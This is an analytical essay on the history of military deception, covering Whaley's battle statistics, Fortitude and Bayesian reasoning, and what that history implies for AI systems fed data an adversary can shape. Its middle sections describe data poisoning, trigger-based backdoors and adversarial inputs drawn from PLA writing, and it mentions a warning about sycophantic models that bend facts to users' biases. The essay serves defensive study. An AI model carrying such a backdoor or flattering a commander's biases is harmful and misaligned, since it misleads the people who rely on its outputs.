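# What the history of military deception implies for AI trained on data an adversary can shape

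## Denial, deception and the points where they can reach an AI system

Military deception is the practice of getting an opponent to misjudge a situation by tampering with the evidence it relies on. Armies have used dummy guns, false radio traffic, planted documents and double agents, and intelligence services have had to work out which of their own reports an enemy wrote for them. Software now does part of that work. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) describes the US military using the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and Russia, China and Israel adopting their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems to support commanders' decisions. Such systems learn from and act on data, some of which an opponent can reach. It is an open question whether the history of fooling people is any guide to fooling machines, and the answer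 depends partly on what counts as deception.

*The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), which draws on Bruce's years in the US effort against foreign deception, defines denial as activity meant to eliminate or degrade an opponent's collection of intelligence. Camouflage nets and encryption are examples. Deception is the planting of material where an opponent's intelligence services or public will pick it up, in order to sway the people who produce or read intelligence. The material may be false, misleading or "true but tailored", meaning accurate but selected for its effect. A channel is any route by which information reaches the target, such as a spy, a satellite, a newspaper or a website.

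Deceivers usually need both denial and deception. The Soviet Union built deep underground command posts near Chekov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, and disguised them so that they looked like research sites in American overhead imagery. The disguise combined denial, which hid the bunkers, with deception, which showed a research site in their place. According to Bruce, US Air Force analysts worked out the truth in the early 1980s, after comparing ten years of imagery.

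In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) define deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". The deceiver aims first to shape what the target believes, then to influence its actions through that belief, and finally to benefit from those actions. They would measure success by the benefit. For an AI target, the counterpart of a belief is an output, such as a label, score or summary. An altered image that makes a recognition program call a tank a bus has achieved only the first aim. Whether it also prevents a missile launch depends on everything that happens after the program produces the label.

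Deception differs from error in being deliberate. A broken sensor or an old map can mislead as badly as a double agent, but only the agent can adapt when someone tries to correct the problem. This difference matters for AI, where much of what goes wrong is ordinary error. Methods for cleaning up random mistakes in data do not account for an opponent who chooses the harmful ones. Checking each item for truth is not enough either, since one practitioner whom Daniel and colleagues cite thought a deception should be 80 to 90 percent true.

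Open propaganda is harder to fence off, because Bruce's definition takes in public opinion and open sources. The workable test is whether the audience can see who is speaking. Listeners can discount a Moscow broadcast about Moscow's peaceful intentions. In the early 1980s, Bruce recounts, White House staff noticed the themes of Soviet propaganda turning up in classified American reporting from secret sources, and wondered why. If someone had planted them there, the same message had turned into deception by changing its channel, because it now looked like a secret the United States had stolen. (Bruce reports the suspicion, and offers no proof of planting.)

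Text from the web often reaches a language model with no reliable sign of who wrote it or why, so an adversary's false material can pass as ordinary text without a spy to plant it. China Military Online's *Beware of "data poisoning" by Japanese right-wing forces* (2026) accuses Japanese groups of feeding falsified material about the Second World War into leading models. Because the accusation comes from an interested party, it is weak evidence about Japan but better evidence that a military outlet regards training data as contested.

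### Confusing a target and convincing it

Suppose an attacker can strike one of two sites and the defender can guard only one. If neither knows the other's choice, the attacker finds an undefended site half the time. If the attacker persuades the defender that a third site is also in danger, the chance of success rises to 2/3. With n credible sites, it is 1 − 1/n. The example comes from the CIA research paper *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* (1980), in a passage reprinted in AKBAN's web post *Weekend quote*. Each added site helps less, since the third adds 1/6 to the attacker's chances and the fourth only 1/12. The invented sites must also be credible both individually and together.

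Daniel and colleagues' model case of ambiguity-increasing deception is Plan Bodyguard, which used threats to Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean to cover the Normandy landings of 1944. The Germans found some of the threats more convincing than others, but together they helped to keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that Germany needed in France.

Misleading deception makes the target certain of something false. In the two-site example, the attacker always succeeds if the defender is sure of the wrong site, even without a third site. Before invading the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany passed off its build-up on the border as an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain and encouraged Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would come first. Fortitude South, the part of the Normandy deception plan that pointed to Calais, used simulated troop concentrations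 and agents' reports to suggest that a larger landing was still to come. Strong German forces waited near Calais for six weeks after D-Day.

In practice the two kinds overlap. Commanders seldom rely entirely on one forecast, and even when the Germans expected the main landing at Calais, they kept some defences along the rest of the coast. A misleading plan that fails to convince the target may still help the deceiver by leaving the target confused.

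Both kinds of deception also work against machines. Filling a radar picture with plausible false contacts raises uncertainty, while a disguise can mislead a recognition program into labelling a launcher as a lorry with high confidence. An operator watching the program's confidence scores might notice the flood of false contacts but would be very unlikely to notice the mislabelled launcher.

### From data to model to action

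An AI model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by training the model on examples, such as satellite images labeled "tank" or "truck". They run each image through the model, a formula scores how far the answer is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the model labels new images fairly well. Nobody has written down what a tank looks like, so everything the model can do with tanks comes from the examples. A language model learns in much the same way, except that the "label" is the next fragment of text. Almost any writing can serve as training data, and developers gather enormous quantities of it, much of it from the web. They then train the model further on examples and ratings that people supply.

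A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use. The model receives an input, such as a camera frame, a radar return or a typed question, and computes an output. Some systems add retrieval, in which software searches a document store or the web when a question comes in and adds what it finds to the input. A newly published page can therefore change an answer within hours, without retraining. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It issues a command to search, run a program or send a message, and other software carries out the command and returns the result as new input.

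Information follows a comparable path in human intelligence work. Daniel and colleagues describe monitors who pick up signals, analysts who weigh them, gatekeepers who decide what goes up the chain, and leaders who act. At any of these stages, a signal may arrive garbled, or someone may misread or discard it. An AI agent can do all of these jobs in one program, which leaves fewer places for a deception to fail by accident and fewer people to question it.

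An opponent can interfere with an AI system at several points. A model is trained on pairs of inputs and correct answers, then applied to new inputs. Data poisoning alters the training pairs. Environment manipulation alters the surroundings that a sensor records as input. An adversarial input is one designed to make that particular model give a wrong answer.

Chinese military writing includes an example of each. Defense One's November 2025 article *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls "counter-AI warfare".

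PLA planners propose poisoning an opponent's data by slipping in corrupted examples, and a 2024 study by PLA researchers lists inserting backdoors as one method. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. For example, a recognition program could pass every acceptance test and then overlook any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. Experiments are needed to determine how much planted data this takes.

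The PLA envisions manipulating the environment with coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of another, and even its engine vibration. This method leaves the model and its training data untouched, and the sensor correctly measures the signals that reach it.

In the PLA scheme, adversarial inputs are "crafted inputs" that exploit weak spots in an algorithm, and PLA analysts urge planners to test how enemy algorithms reach their decisions. Adversarial inputs overlap with camouflage, since a painted pattern can be both. A useful test is whether the trick would also fool a person looking at the same scene. A good inflatable gun would, but a speckled pattern that works only because of a quirk in one model's parameters would not.

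The PLA has practiced this kind of deception as well as written about it. In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, a Blue Force with AI-assisted targeting fired on what looked like Red artillery, but Red had filled the range with decoy guns and false signatures. Blue's shots gave away its own firing points, and it had lost more than half of its fire units when the umpires called a halt. Red achieved all of a deceiver's aims, since Blue believed the false picture, acted on it and suffered losses as a result. The exercise is weak evidence about AI, though. Decoy guns fooled people long before AI-assisted targeting existed, the explanation came from the winning commander, and Defense One does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the sensors or the officers.

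The evidence of Chinese intent is much stronger. In May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, argued for attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together. It proposed attacking computing power by striking data centres or flooding the battlefield with electronic noise. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. The PLA also expects enemies to use such methods against it. It has put false targets into its drone crews' drills, and its newspaper has called for commanders to practise overruling bad advice from their own machines.

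### The argument under test

The case for learning from history runs in four steps:

1. Human targets were most exploitable under conditions that historians can identify.
2. Some of these conditions are structural, meaning that they follow from the target's access to evidence, whoever or whatever the target is. Others are psychological, and follow from how human minds or organisations work.
3. AI systems in war and intelligence meet the structural conditions.
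4. Defences that worked for human targets should therefore help AI systems too.

Each of these could be false.

Writers on deception largely agree about the conditions for success. *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) names four things a successful campaign needs or benefits from: a coherent plan, an understanding of how the target sees the world, channels that reach the target, and feedback on how it is reacting. Daniel and colleagues compare the advice of an Allied planner from 1944 with that of a German general writing six years later, and find that they largely agree on secrecy, plausibility and adapting to events. Agreement between former enemies is some evidence, but both men were giving advice rather than testing it. To test whether these conditions matter, we would need to know whether deceptions work less often without them, which is hard to check because deceivers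 in the historical record nearly always gain something. Failed deceptions are more informative. In 1943 the Allies simulated a cross-Channel invasion under the name Cockade, but the Germans did not reinforce the French coast because they judged that Britain lacked the forces. For Fortitude, the Allies invented enough divisions to double their apparent strength, and the threat to Calais remained credible.

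Mathematics supports the view that some weaknesses to deception have nothing to do with psychology. Hespanha's *Application and Value of Deception* analyses a game between two strictly rational players, in which an attacker must choose between two targets and a defender divides three units between them, with the option of leaving one unit in plain view. If the defender controls everything the attacker sees, the attacker can do no better than ignore it and toss a coin. The attacker's own sensors help if they are at least as likely to detect two camouflaged units as one on display. In that case the attacker should strike whichever target looks undefended, even though the defender may be manipulating appearances. If the sensors fall below that threshold, and two units protect a target well enough that the defender loses little by bluffing, the sensors are worthless. Limited computation creates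 a similar weakness. Hespanha notes that people exploited early chess computers with moves whose harmful consequences lay beyond the machine's search.

The players in Hespanha's game know they may be lied to and discount what they observe accordingly. Losing the use of their sensors is less serious than keeping an army at Calais for six weeks, and the more serious kind of failure may still require a human mind. The claim that the weakness is structural would fail if, in case after case, removing the human element removed the weakness. German intelligence trusted its agents in Britain partly because it had few other sources there, which is a structural problem. But Daniel and colleagues add that the spymasters' pay depended on how well their agents performed, and no machine has that motive. If pay was the main reason for the misplaced trust, the case offers little to anyone defending a machine.

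Each AI system has to be assessed separately to see whether it meets the structural conditions. A radar classifier whose owner recorded and guarded all its training data is hard to poison but still highly vulnerable to decoys. A language model that takes in text from the web is exposed to many more kinds of deception. The claim would fail for any system that learns only from data of known provenance (a record of where each item came from and who could have altered it), compares sensors that no opponent can alter together, and gives outsiders no way to practise deceiving it. The psychological conditions may also apply through the user. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports a *PLA Daily* warning about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. Such a model reinforces the biases a commander already has.

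The conclusion about defences does not follow automatically from the rest, because people and AI systems could share a weakness but need different remedies. Two models trained on the same scraped web pages are not independent witnesses, as two agents in different cities may be, because one poisoned page can reach both models. A wary analyst can ask why a document turned up when it did, whereas a general instruction to be suspicious might only make a model reject more true reports. The defences would fail to carry over if, in trials, those with a good record among people left AI systems just as easy to fool, or protected them only by making them reject so much genuine evidence that they stopped being useful.

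## How often deception worked, and how far the record can be trusted

Most figures on how often military deception works go back to one collection of battles. Barton Whaley, an American political scientist, began it in the late 1960s while studying why Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union came as a surprise. The usual explanation of such surprises came from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which argued that irrelevant reports, or "noise", had obscured the true warnings. Whaley needed many cases to find out whether noise or deception accounted for more surprises.

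The resulting study, *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), covers 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. Its core is a list of 68 cases in which a war, a campaign or a major battle opened with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both. Whaley thought this list almost complete. Whaley added 47 selected examples of surprise or deception on a smaller, tactical scale, and 53 selected battles in which specific evidence indicated that there was neither.

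Whaley counted an attack as a surprise if the victim had not predicted it, and an act as deception if it was meant to mislead, so a victim's unprompted misreading did not qualify. For each case, Whaley looked at both sides' plans and expectations, the warnings, the leaks, the casualties and the result. Whaley also counted the kinds of channel the deceiver used, as a rough measure of the plan's sophistication. In 1979 Whaley enlarged the collection to 232 engagements from 20 wars, ending in 1973.

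Nothing comparable exists for earlier centuries, though there are many stories of ruses. *Weaving the Tangled Web* (Rein, 2018), a US Army volume of case studies, mentions the Trojan Horse, Washington's Christmas attack on Trenton and "Quaker guns", logs painted black to look like cannon. These make poor data because the horse is a legend, Trenton is an example of surprise more than of planted evidence, and nobody knows how often Quaker guns failed to fool the enemy.

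The closest thing to an earlier survey is the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart's 1929 study of 240 campaigns from 405 BC to 1918. He counted "indirect" approaches to the enemy, a wider category than deception, and found only six campaigns in which a direct approach to the main enemy army had been decisive. Critics replied that he called an operation indirect only if it had succeeded. Two of his strongest supporters, Archibald Wavell and T. E. Lawrence, privately made a similar complaint, according to Whaley. Whaley's own collection is open to some of the same objections.

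### The numbers

In the enlarged collection, surprise occurred in 123 of the 131 engagements with deception (94 percent) and in about a third of those without it.

Similarly, Heuer (1981) reports in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that, among the 68 strategic cases of 1969, deception succeeded in 91 percent of those in which someone tried it. Secrecy alone rarely explains the results. Some warning reached the victim in every case, and Whaley credits the attacker's security measures with at most 4 of 61 strategic surprises and 7 of 54 tactical ones.

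Whaley made bolder claims at a seminar for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in April 1972. According to a summary of the talk that introduces *Deception*, by Davis and Grabo, two officials who worked on warning of foreign attacks, attackers lost only one of 50 battles that began with intense surprise and far exceeded their objectives in 17. In 50 battles without initial surprise, they lost 30 and substantially exceeded their hopes in one. Attackers inflicted an average of 15 casualties for each one they suffered when they had surprise, and 1.7 when they did not. Whaley also said that planning a deception improved the chances of gaining surprise eightfold.

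That last figure varies too much to use in planning, because it depends on which battles are included and on whether "chances" means probability or odds. In the enlarged collection, surprise was just under three times as probable with deception as without it, but the odds of surprise were about thirty times as high.

Whaley's data also allow a comparison between deceptions that fitted what the target already expected and those that did not. The reasons why existing beliefs might matter belong to psychology and to the theory of evidence, but the counts are simple:

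| Deception plan | Engagements | Surprise | No surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted the target's preconceptions | 110 | 106 (96%) | 4 (4%) |
| Did not fit them | 21 | 17 (81%) | 4 (19%) |
| Total | 131 | 123 (94%) | 8 (6%) |

The failure rate is about five times higher in the second row, but that rate rests on four failures. The chi-square test, the usual test for such a table, is unreliable when any expected count is below about five. If fit made no difference, we would expect about 1.3 of the eight failures (8 × 21/131) among the 21 engagements in the second row.

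Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. If fit is irrelevant and the number of failures is fixed at eight, every way of distributing them among the 131 engagements is equally likely. The probability that exactly k of them land in the second row is then C(21, k) × C(110, 8 − k) / C(131, 8), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding this up for k from 4 to 8 gives a probability of 0.023, and the two-sided version of the test gives the same answer here. The chi-square test would have given 0.007, which considerably overstates the evidence.

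Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about once in 44 tries, which is some evidence that plans work better when they suit the target's expectations. But this evidence is fragile. If Whaley had judged just one of the four failures in the second row to fit the target's preconceptions, the probability would rise to 0.10, and few researchers would report a difference. These judgements were also hard to make without being influenced by the outcome. Once we know that an army was surprised, we can easily find some belief its commanders held that the enemy's plan suited.

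Eight failures are also too few to estimate the size of the difference precisely. If we treat the engagements as a random sample, the 95 percent range for the failure rate is roughly 1 to 9 percent for plans that fitted and 5 to 42 percent for plans that did not. Dividing the failures further by country, channel or number of earlier false alarms leaves almost nothing to compare. The engagements are not in fact a random sample. Whaley avoided statistical tests for this reason, and warned that the 1969 findings gave no statistically valid basis for judging other battles, particularly those outside the period.

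In the second row, where the plan went against what the target believed, surprise still followed in 17 cases but not in four. A deception can therefore achieve surprise without matching what the target already believes.

### How the cases were found

The comparison between battles with and without deception looks much more secure, because the gap in their rates of surprise, 94 percent against a third, is far too large to be luck. But Whaley sought out the 53 battles in the 1969 study that had neither surprise nor deception, to provide the sharpest possible contrast. The rate of surprise without deception therefore depends on how many of these battles he chose to include.

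The rate of surprise without deception depends heavily on how many battles Whaley picked for having neither. Surprise followed in about a third of the enlarged collection's 101 engagements without deception, or about 34. Suppose the collection kept all 53 of the battles that Whaley had picked for having neither. Without them, the rate would have been 34 of 48, or about 70 percent, and deception would seem to add much less. If he had instead picked twice as many, it would have been 34 of 154, or 22 percent. Ordinary battles that surprised nobody were probably far more numerous than 53, so the true rate may well be lower than a third, but the collection can't show whether it is.

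The search for deceptions was also uneven. Only six of the cases were already labelled as deception when Whaley came across them. About halfway through the research, Whaley adopted the rule of looking closely for even faint hints of deception wherever a source reported surprise, then searching for confirmation. This is a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it favours successful ones. The rule would not have led Whaley to a ruse that surprised nobody, so Whaley would have noticed one only if it was conspicuous.

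The casualty figures may overstate the link between surprise and easy victory. When he looked for cases, Whaley treated very uneven casualties, and results far better or worse than expected, as clues to surprise or deception. A few massacres can also easily dominate an average of casualty ratios.

Other deception plans never led to a battle. One was Cockade, the failed invasion hoax of 1943. Its main feint, Starkey, sent ships towards Boulogne in September to draw the German air force into a fight, but the Germans largely ignored it. Because no landing followed, there was no battle in which the Germans could have been surprised, and Cockade has no entry in Whaley's 1969 list of cases.

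The rule about battles was not absolute, though. Whaley included Germany's pretence, kept up into 1942, that it still planned to invade Britain after Hitler had given up the idea. The hoax kept the British expecting an invasion for more than a year. A hoax that misleads a government for that long is probably more likely to enter the record than one that hardly anybody on the other side noticed.

Adding Cockade to the enlarged collection would only change the total from 123 successes in 131 attempts to 123 in 132. It would take 33 missing failures to lower the success rate to 75 percent. Nobody knows whether that many are missing, because deception plans are among the most secret papers armies keep, and staffs whose plans achieved nothing have little reason to write memoirs about them.

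Historians make the imbalance worse. Heuer points out that they are more interested in deception than in its absence, so successful cases come to mind easily and people overestimate how common deception is. Cases in which someone wrongly suspected deception are even harder to find, although Whaley found a few among ten cases in which an enemy obtained detailed war plans. More recent work hasn't corrected the problem. Rein's volume contains twelve case studies, which according to its introduction are successful deceptions, mostly from operations involving the US Army and its principal allies and opponents. An officer can learn from such a collection how a good plan was put together, but not what distinguishes it from a bad one.

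### Whether deception caused the surprise

A side can be surprised without having believed a false story. Whaley defines deception by what the deceiver intended, while surprise is defined by what the victim failed to predict. A case can therefore meet both definitions even if the planted evidence never reached the victim's decision-makers.

As part of the deception for the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies simulated the radio traffic of an army in Scotland that was supposedly preparing to invade Norway. German forces stayed in Norway, and the radio deception received credit for keeping them there. But the Germans were not listening to the simulated traffic, so it could not have influenced them. Reports from double agents may have helped to keep the troops in place, and so may Hitler's long-standing anxiety about Norway.

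The deceivers were in a poor position to notice the mistake, because they knew what they had sent and saw the enemy do what they wanted. Whaley's evidence has the same gap, since his 1969 study was finished shortly before the British and American governments began to open their wartime deception files. For the Norwegian part of the plan, the only detailed account then in print had come from J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, in 1946. An account from the deceiving side can establish that a message was sent, but the target's records are needed to establish whether anyone received it, believed it and changed a decision because of it. Whether an AI system received a message is easier to check, provided its owner keeps a log of what it took in.

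A target can also be deceived without being surprised in the relevant sense. By the evening of 6 June 1944, every German commander in France knew that the Allies had landed in Normandy, but forces stayed near Calais because the Germans falsely expected a second landing there. A yes-or-no entry for surprise at the start of a battle misses this false expectation, which was arguably the most valuable part of the deception. Whaley also called the measure crude and argued that surprise is probably never total or entirely absent.

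Even where the target believed the story, the attacker's other advantages may have produced the surprise. An army that can run a deception usually has a capable staff, good intelligence and some time to prepare, which would help it surprise an enemy anyway. A commander who finds out what the enemy expects, in order to exploit it, also learns where the enemy is weak. Whaley reported that more effort on deception went with greater surprise, but careful commanders probably put more effort into the rest of the operation too.

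The commanders' talent may also explain some of the successes. Whaley found that by the twentieth century most leaders left deception to their staffs. He was sure of only seven exceptions, Churchill, Hitler, Wavell, Rommel, Alexander, MacArthur and Dayan, and described them as unorthodox and imaginative men. If many of the successes belong to commanders like Rommel and MacArthur, their generalship deserves some of the credit. Commanders also choose when to attempt deception, so the 94 percent success rate covers only attempts that somebody thought worth making. It can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary attempt to fool an army would work, let alone an attempt to fool a piece of software.

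A proper test would hold the commander, the forces and the terrain constant and change only the deception. Historians can't run such a test, so Whaley suggested matched sets of war games, with and without deception. The experiment is much easier with AI systems. A researcher can run one model on the same material with and without the planted evidence, repeat this thousands of times and count every failure, including the unremarkable ones, so in this respect the evidence can be much better than the historical record.

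### Later work on the same cases

In an introduction written for a 2007 reprint of *Stratagem*, Whaley said he knew of no true attempt to replicate it, only of three substantial studies that had grown out of it. William Harris wrote a critique for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in 1973. Ronald Sherwin analysed 93 strategic deceptions in 1982, and John Van Vleet studied tactical ones in 1985. Sherwin and Van Vleet both took their data from Whaley's enlarged collection, so any errors in the original coding carried over into their studies.

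A figure that has reached a wider audience also rests on Whaley's data. Bruce, writing in 2020, cites a systematic study of 161 cases between 1914 and 1972 in which deception succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The figure comes from a 2005 book chapter, which took it from Heuer's calculations using that data. A reader who met it in several places might easily mistake it for several findings. Bruce adds that deception is rarely attempted. If that is right, a collection in which 131 of 232 engagements involved deception is far from representative of war.

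Bruce's own review of eight major American intelligence failures is separate evidence, though it concerns intelligence services more than battlefields. It found that denial was a cause of all eight failures and deception a cause of six. The eight were Pearl Harbor, the Cuban missile crisis, the Yom Kippur War of 1973, the Iranian revolution, the Soviet biological weapons programme, India's nuclear tests, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

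The eight out of eight figure is the more striking of the two but the less informative, because Bruce chose only failures and so had nothing to compare them with. Every serious opponent hides things from American intelligence, so denial was presumably at work in the successes as well. To learn how much denial raises the risk of failure, we would also need to count how often the opponent had hidden something in cases that intelligence got right. Bruce was also arguing for rebuilding American work against deception, and the review supports that argument. That doesn't make the review wrong, but it would help if someone with no stake in the answer also judged the cases.

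Readers might well disagree about individual cases. Wohlstetter explained Pearl Harbor by noise, but Whaley re-examined the attack and concluded that skilful Japanese deception mattered more. The Soviet effort to hide missiles in Cuba could count as a success or a failure, depending on whether it is judged before or after the United States discovered them. Davis and Grabo describe the effort as superbly executed, with no specific leaks about the plans or the cargoes below deck until that discovery.

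## Beliefs the target already holds

Deception planners have long thought it easier to keep an opponent believing something than to change their mind. This is Magruder's principle, the first of ten maxims in the US Army's *FM 90-2*, a manual on battlefield deception. In support, the manual cites Whaley's count that 106 of the 110 deceptions that fitted the target's expectations achieved surprise.

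### The landing that Germany expected

The Germans already expected an invasion near Calais when Fortitude, the deception plan for the Normandy landings, began. According to *The Germans in France, 1940-1944*, a chapter of the Canadian official history, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, told the high command in October 1943 that the Allies would most likely attack across the narrow part of the Channel, even though the defences were strongest there. Rundstedt and Hitler had good reasons to believe this. *Strategic Deception* (Donovan, 2002) says they thought the Allies would want a short crossing, short supply lines and fighter cover from airfields in England. Germany also planned to bombard England with long-range weapons from this coast, which gave the Allies another reason to seize it.

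Hitler's expectations were not entirely fixed. In late April and early May 1944 he insisted on strengthening Normandy and Brittany, and historians still don't know why. But on 27 May he told the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, that he expected the invasion in the Pas-de-Calais. He would not move troops away from there even if a preliminary assault came in Normandy or Brittany, as Unseen Histories' *Double Crossing Hitler* recounts. So he could take Normandy seriously and still believe the main attack would come at Calais.

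The Allies knew about this belief from codebreaking and built the plan around it. Donovan lists three objectives. The Allies first wanted the Germans to expect an invasion of Norway. Once they could no longer hide the build-up in southern England, they wanted the Germans to think it was aimed at Calais. After the landing, they wanted Normandy to look like a diversion.

To support the last two of these aims, the Allies invented the First United States Army Group, supposedly based in south-east England. They put dummy landing craft in estuaries and sent false radio traffic from Dover. Pattison's *D-Day's Bodyguard* describes signallers there working round the clock on coded messages whose meaning they didn't know. Double agents reported on the same imaginary force. According to Klein, one of them told Berlin three days after the landing that Normandy was a "red herring" and offered as proof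 that General Patton was still in England.

German intelligence's own mistakes made the story more convincing. It estimated that General Eisenhower had 78 divisions in England when he had 37. Some of the extra divisions were Canadian, because the Germans had mistaken the numbers of a tank regiment, an artillery regiment and an infantry battalion for those of divisions. A review of the English-language press in their own files could have corrected the Canadian figures.

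The Germans also missed some of the evidence that the Allies meant them to see. Canadian troops moved into Kent, apparently as part of the deception, but the German map for D-Day showed them elsewhere, although an agent had reported one of their headquarters near Dover. Heuer gives a general reason why such lapses did little harm to the deception. A deceiver who reinforces what the target expects has a large margin for error, whereas one who needs to change the target's mind can fail if the target misses a single signal.

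### Seven weeks after the landing

*The Campaign in North-West Europe* (1952), a preliminary narrative by Canada's Historical Section (G.S.), Army Headquarters, traces the belief through German war diaries. On 9 June the German Fifteenth Army, which held the coast around Calais, was making its last preparations to meet a major assault on Belgium, which it expected the next day. On 3 July Army Group B, the headquarters above it, counted 33 Allied divisions in Normandy and 64 large formations still in Britain. It could not tell where the invented army group would go, but expected a landing around the Somme or between there and the Seine.

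Because of this uncertainty, Hitler ordered on 7 July that Fifteenth Army's large reserves stay where they were until it became clear whether the American army group would make a second landing or reinforce Normandy. On 21 July the Germans judged a second landing less probable. They stopped expecting one on 27 July, 51 days after D-Day, when Fifteenth Army's infantry began moving to Normandy. According to Pattison, they still believed in August that the invented army group existed.

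The real reserve in Britain was far smaller than 64 formations. In late July the United States had three divisions on their way to France, two more ready to follow, and two airborne divisions refitting, according to *The Breakout and Pursuit to the Seine*, a chapter of an American official history.

It is harder to say how much the belief harmed Germany. The Canadian official history, in a chapter reproduced by Project 44, judges that the forces held back could probably have changed the outcome in Normandy. But Fifteenth Army did send part of an infantry division across the Seine the day after the landing, and its first armoured division left for Normandy on 19 July. Allied aircraft would also have hit any larger movement hard. The commander of one armoured division told a colleague on 7 June that he had been on the road for eight hours and had spent four of them in a ditch. The war diaries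 are good evidence that the belief lasted, but the claim that it decided the battle is a guess about what would have happened without it.

### Why beliefs resist evidence

Heuer attributes this kind of persistence to three habits of mind, drawing on experiments on ordinary perception and judgement. First, people tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the evidence is unclear. In a 1964 experiment by Bruner and Potter, people who had first seen a blurred image had more trouble recognising it even after it became clearer. Intelligence analysts are in a similar position because they start work on a problem when the evidence is at its worst. A policymaker who first looks at the problem a month later may see it more accurately.

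People also hold on to a belief when the evidence against it arrives in small pieces. Each report is too weak to overturn the belief by itself, so the analyst explains it away and never considers the reports together. In their review of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the American intelligence services found this problem among their own analysts, who had compared each day's reports with the previous day's and turned out assessments as if on an assembly line.

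Finally, impressions persist after the evidence for them is discredited. In a 1975 experiment that Heuer describes, Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores unrelated to their answers. They then revealed that the scores were fake. Participants who had received high scores still thought they were good at the task, and those with low scores still thought they were bad at it. Observers kept the false impression too. Heuer suggests that people invent an explanation for the evidence, and that the explanation still seems plausible after the evidence is discredited.

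In a wartime case that looks much the same, British intelligence tried to expose one of its own double agents, hoping this would make the others look more reliable. The Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides, however obvious he made it.

These habits hinder a deceiver who needs to change the target's mind. Heuer advises such a deceiver to begin with strong, obvious evidence and follow it quickly with more. If the deceiver begins with hints, the target may forget or misread them before the dramatic evidence arrives.

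The theory fits Fortitude well, but that supports it less than it seems to. Heuer acknowledged that it is hard to show that a particular mental habit was the main cause of a particular historical mistake. Some of the German staffs' stubbornness needs no psychological explanation, and they had other reasons to cling to their view, including a leader whose headquarters treated unwelcome reports as defeatism.

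### What a perfect reasoner would do

Suppose a staff is 90 percent sure that the main landing will come at Calais, so that the odds are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A staff that is 90 percent confident in a belief holds it at odds of 9 to 1. Evidence that is 11 times as likely if the belief is true raises the odds to 99 to 1, or 99 percent. To lower its confidence to 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, even a staff with no mental biases would need evidence that is 9 × 9 = 81 times as likely if the alternative is true.

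The comparison can mislead, though, because evidence 11 times likelier under the alternative would cut the staff's confidence from 90 percent to 45, a much bigger change than the rise from 90 to 99. Strong beliefs still respond to evidence, but the deceiver has less to do when the target already holds the belief. It would have to supply all the evidence needed to move a staff from 10 percent to 90. If the staff starts at 90 percent, the deceiver can let through true evidence 27 times likelier under the alternative, and the staff will still think there is a 25 percent chance of a landing at Calais. That might be enough to stop a cautious commander from moving troops away from the coast.

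A strong belief also affects which sources seem trustworthy. Suppose the staff is 90 percent sure that a landing is coming at Calais. It also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a certain agent knows the truth and reports it, and a 20 percent chance that he is guessing by coin toss. The agent reports that no landing is coming at Calais. A knowledgeable agent would send this report only if the staff's belief were wrong, so the probability that he is knowledgeable and sends it is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability that he is guessing and sends it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The staff's trust in him should therefore fall to 0.08/0.18, or 44 percent. If he had reported that the landing was coming at Calais, its trust should have risen to 0.72/0.82, or 88 percent. A planted agent therefore gains credibility by agreeing with the target, even when the target reasons perfectly.

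Fortitude also made the true evidence less informative. Hitler already expected a preliminary landing away from Calais, so from his point of view the Normandy landing was about as likely whether or not a larger one at Calais was to follow. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio near 1 and leaves a belief almost unchanged. The quiet at Calais in early July was also weak evidence, because the Germans had calculated that the moon and tides would favour a landing in the middle of the month. They began to give up the idea of a Calais landing soon after mid-July, as a sensible observer might have done.

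Part of an existing belief's advantage follows from Bayes' rule, but Heuer also describes two psychological errors. The first is failing to add up small reports. Evidence that arrives in pieces should have the same effect as evidence that arrives together. Four independent reports, each three times as likely under the alternative as under the existing belief, have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. They should lower the staff's confidence in the existing belief from 90 percent to 75, then 50, 25 and 10. An analyst who dismisses each one as too weak to matter stays at 90. The second error is letting a report keep some influence after learning that it was fake, when its effect should be removed completely.

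### Whether models have preconceptions

A language model's parameters make some answers more probable than others before it receives any evidence. This is its closest equivalent to a preconception, and it is much easier to measure than a general's. A researcher can ask the model a question, record the answer and its probability, then ask again with a document that contradicts the answer.

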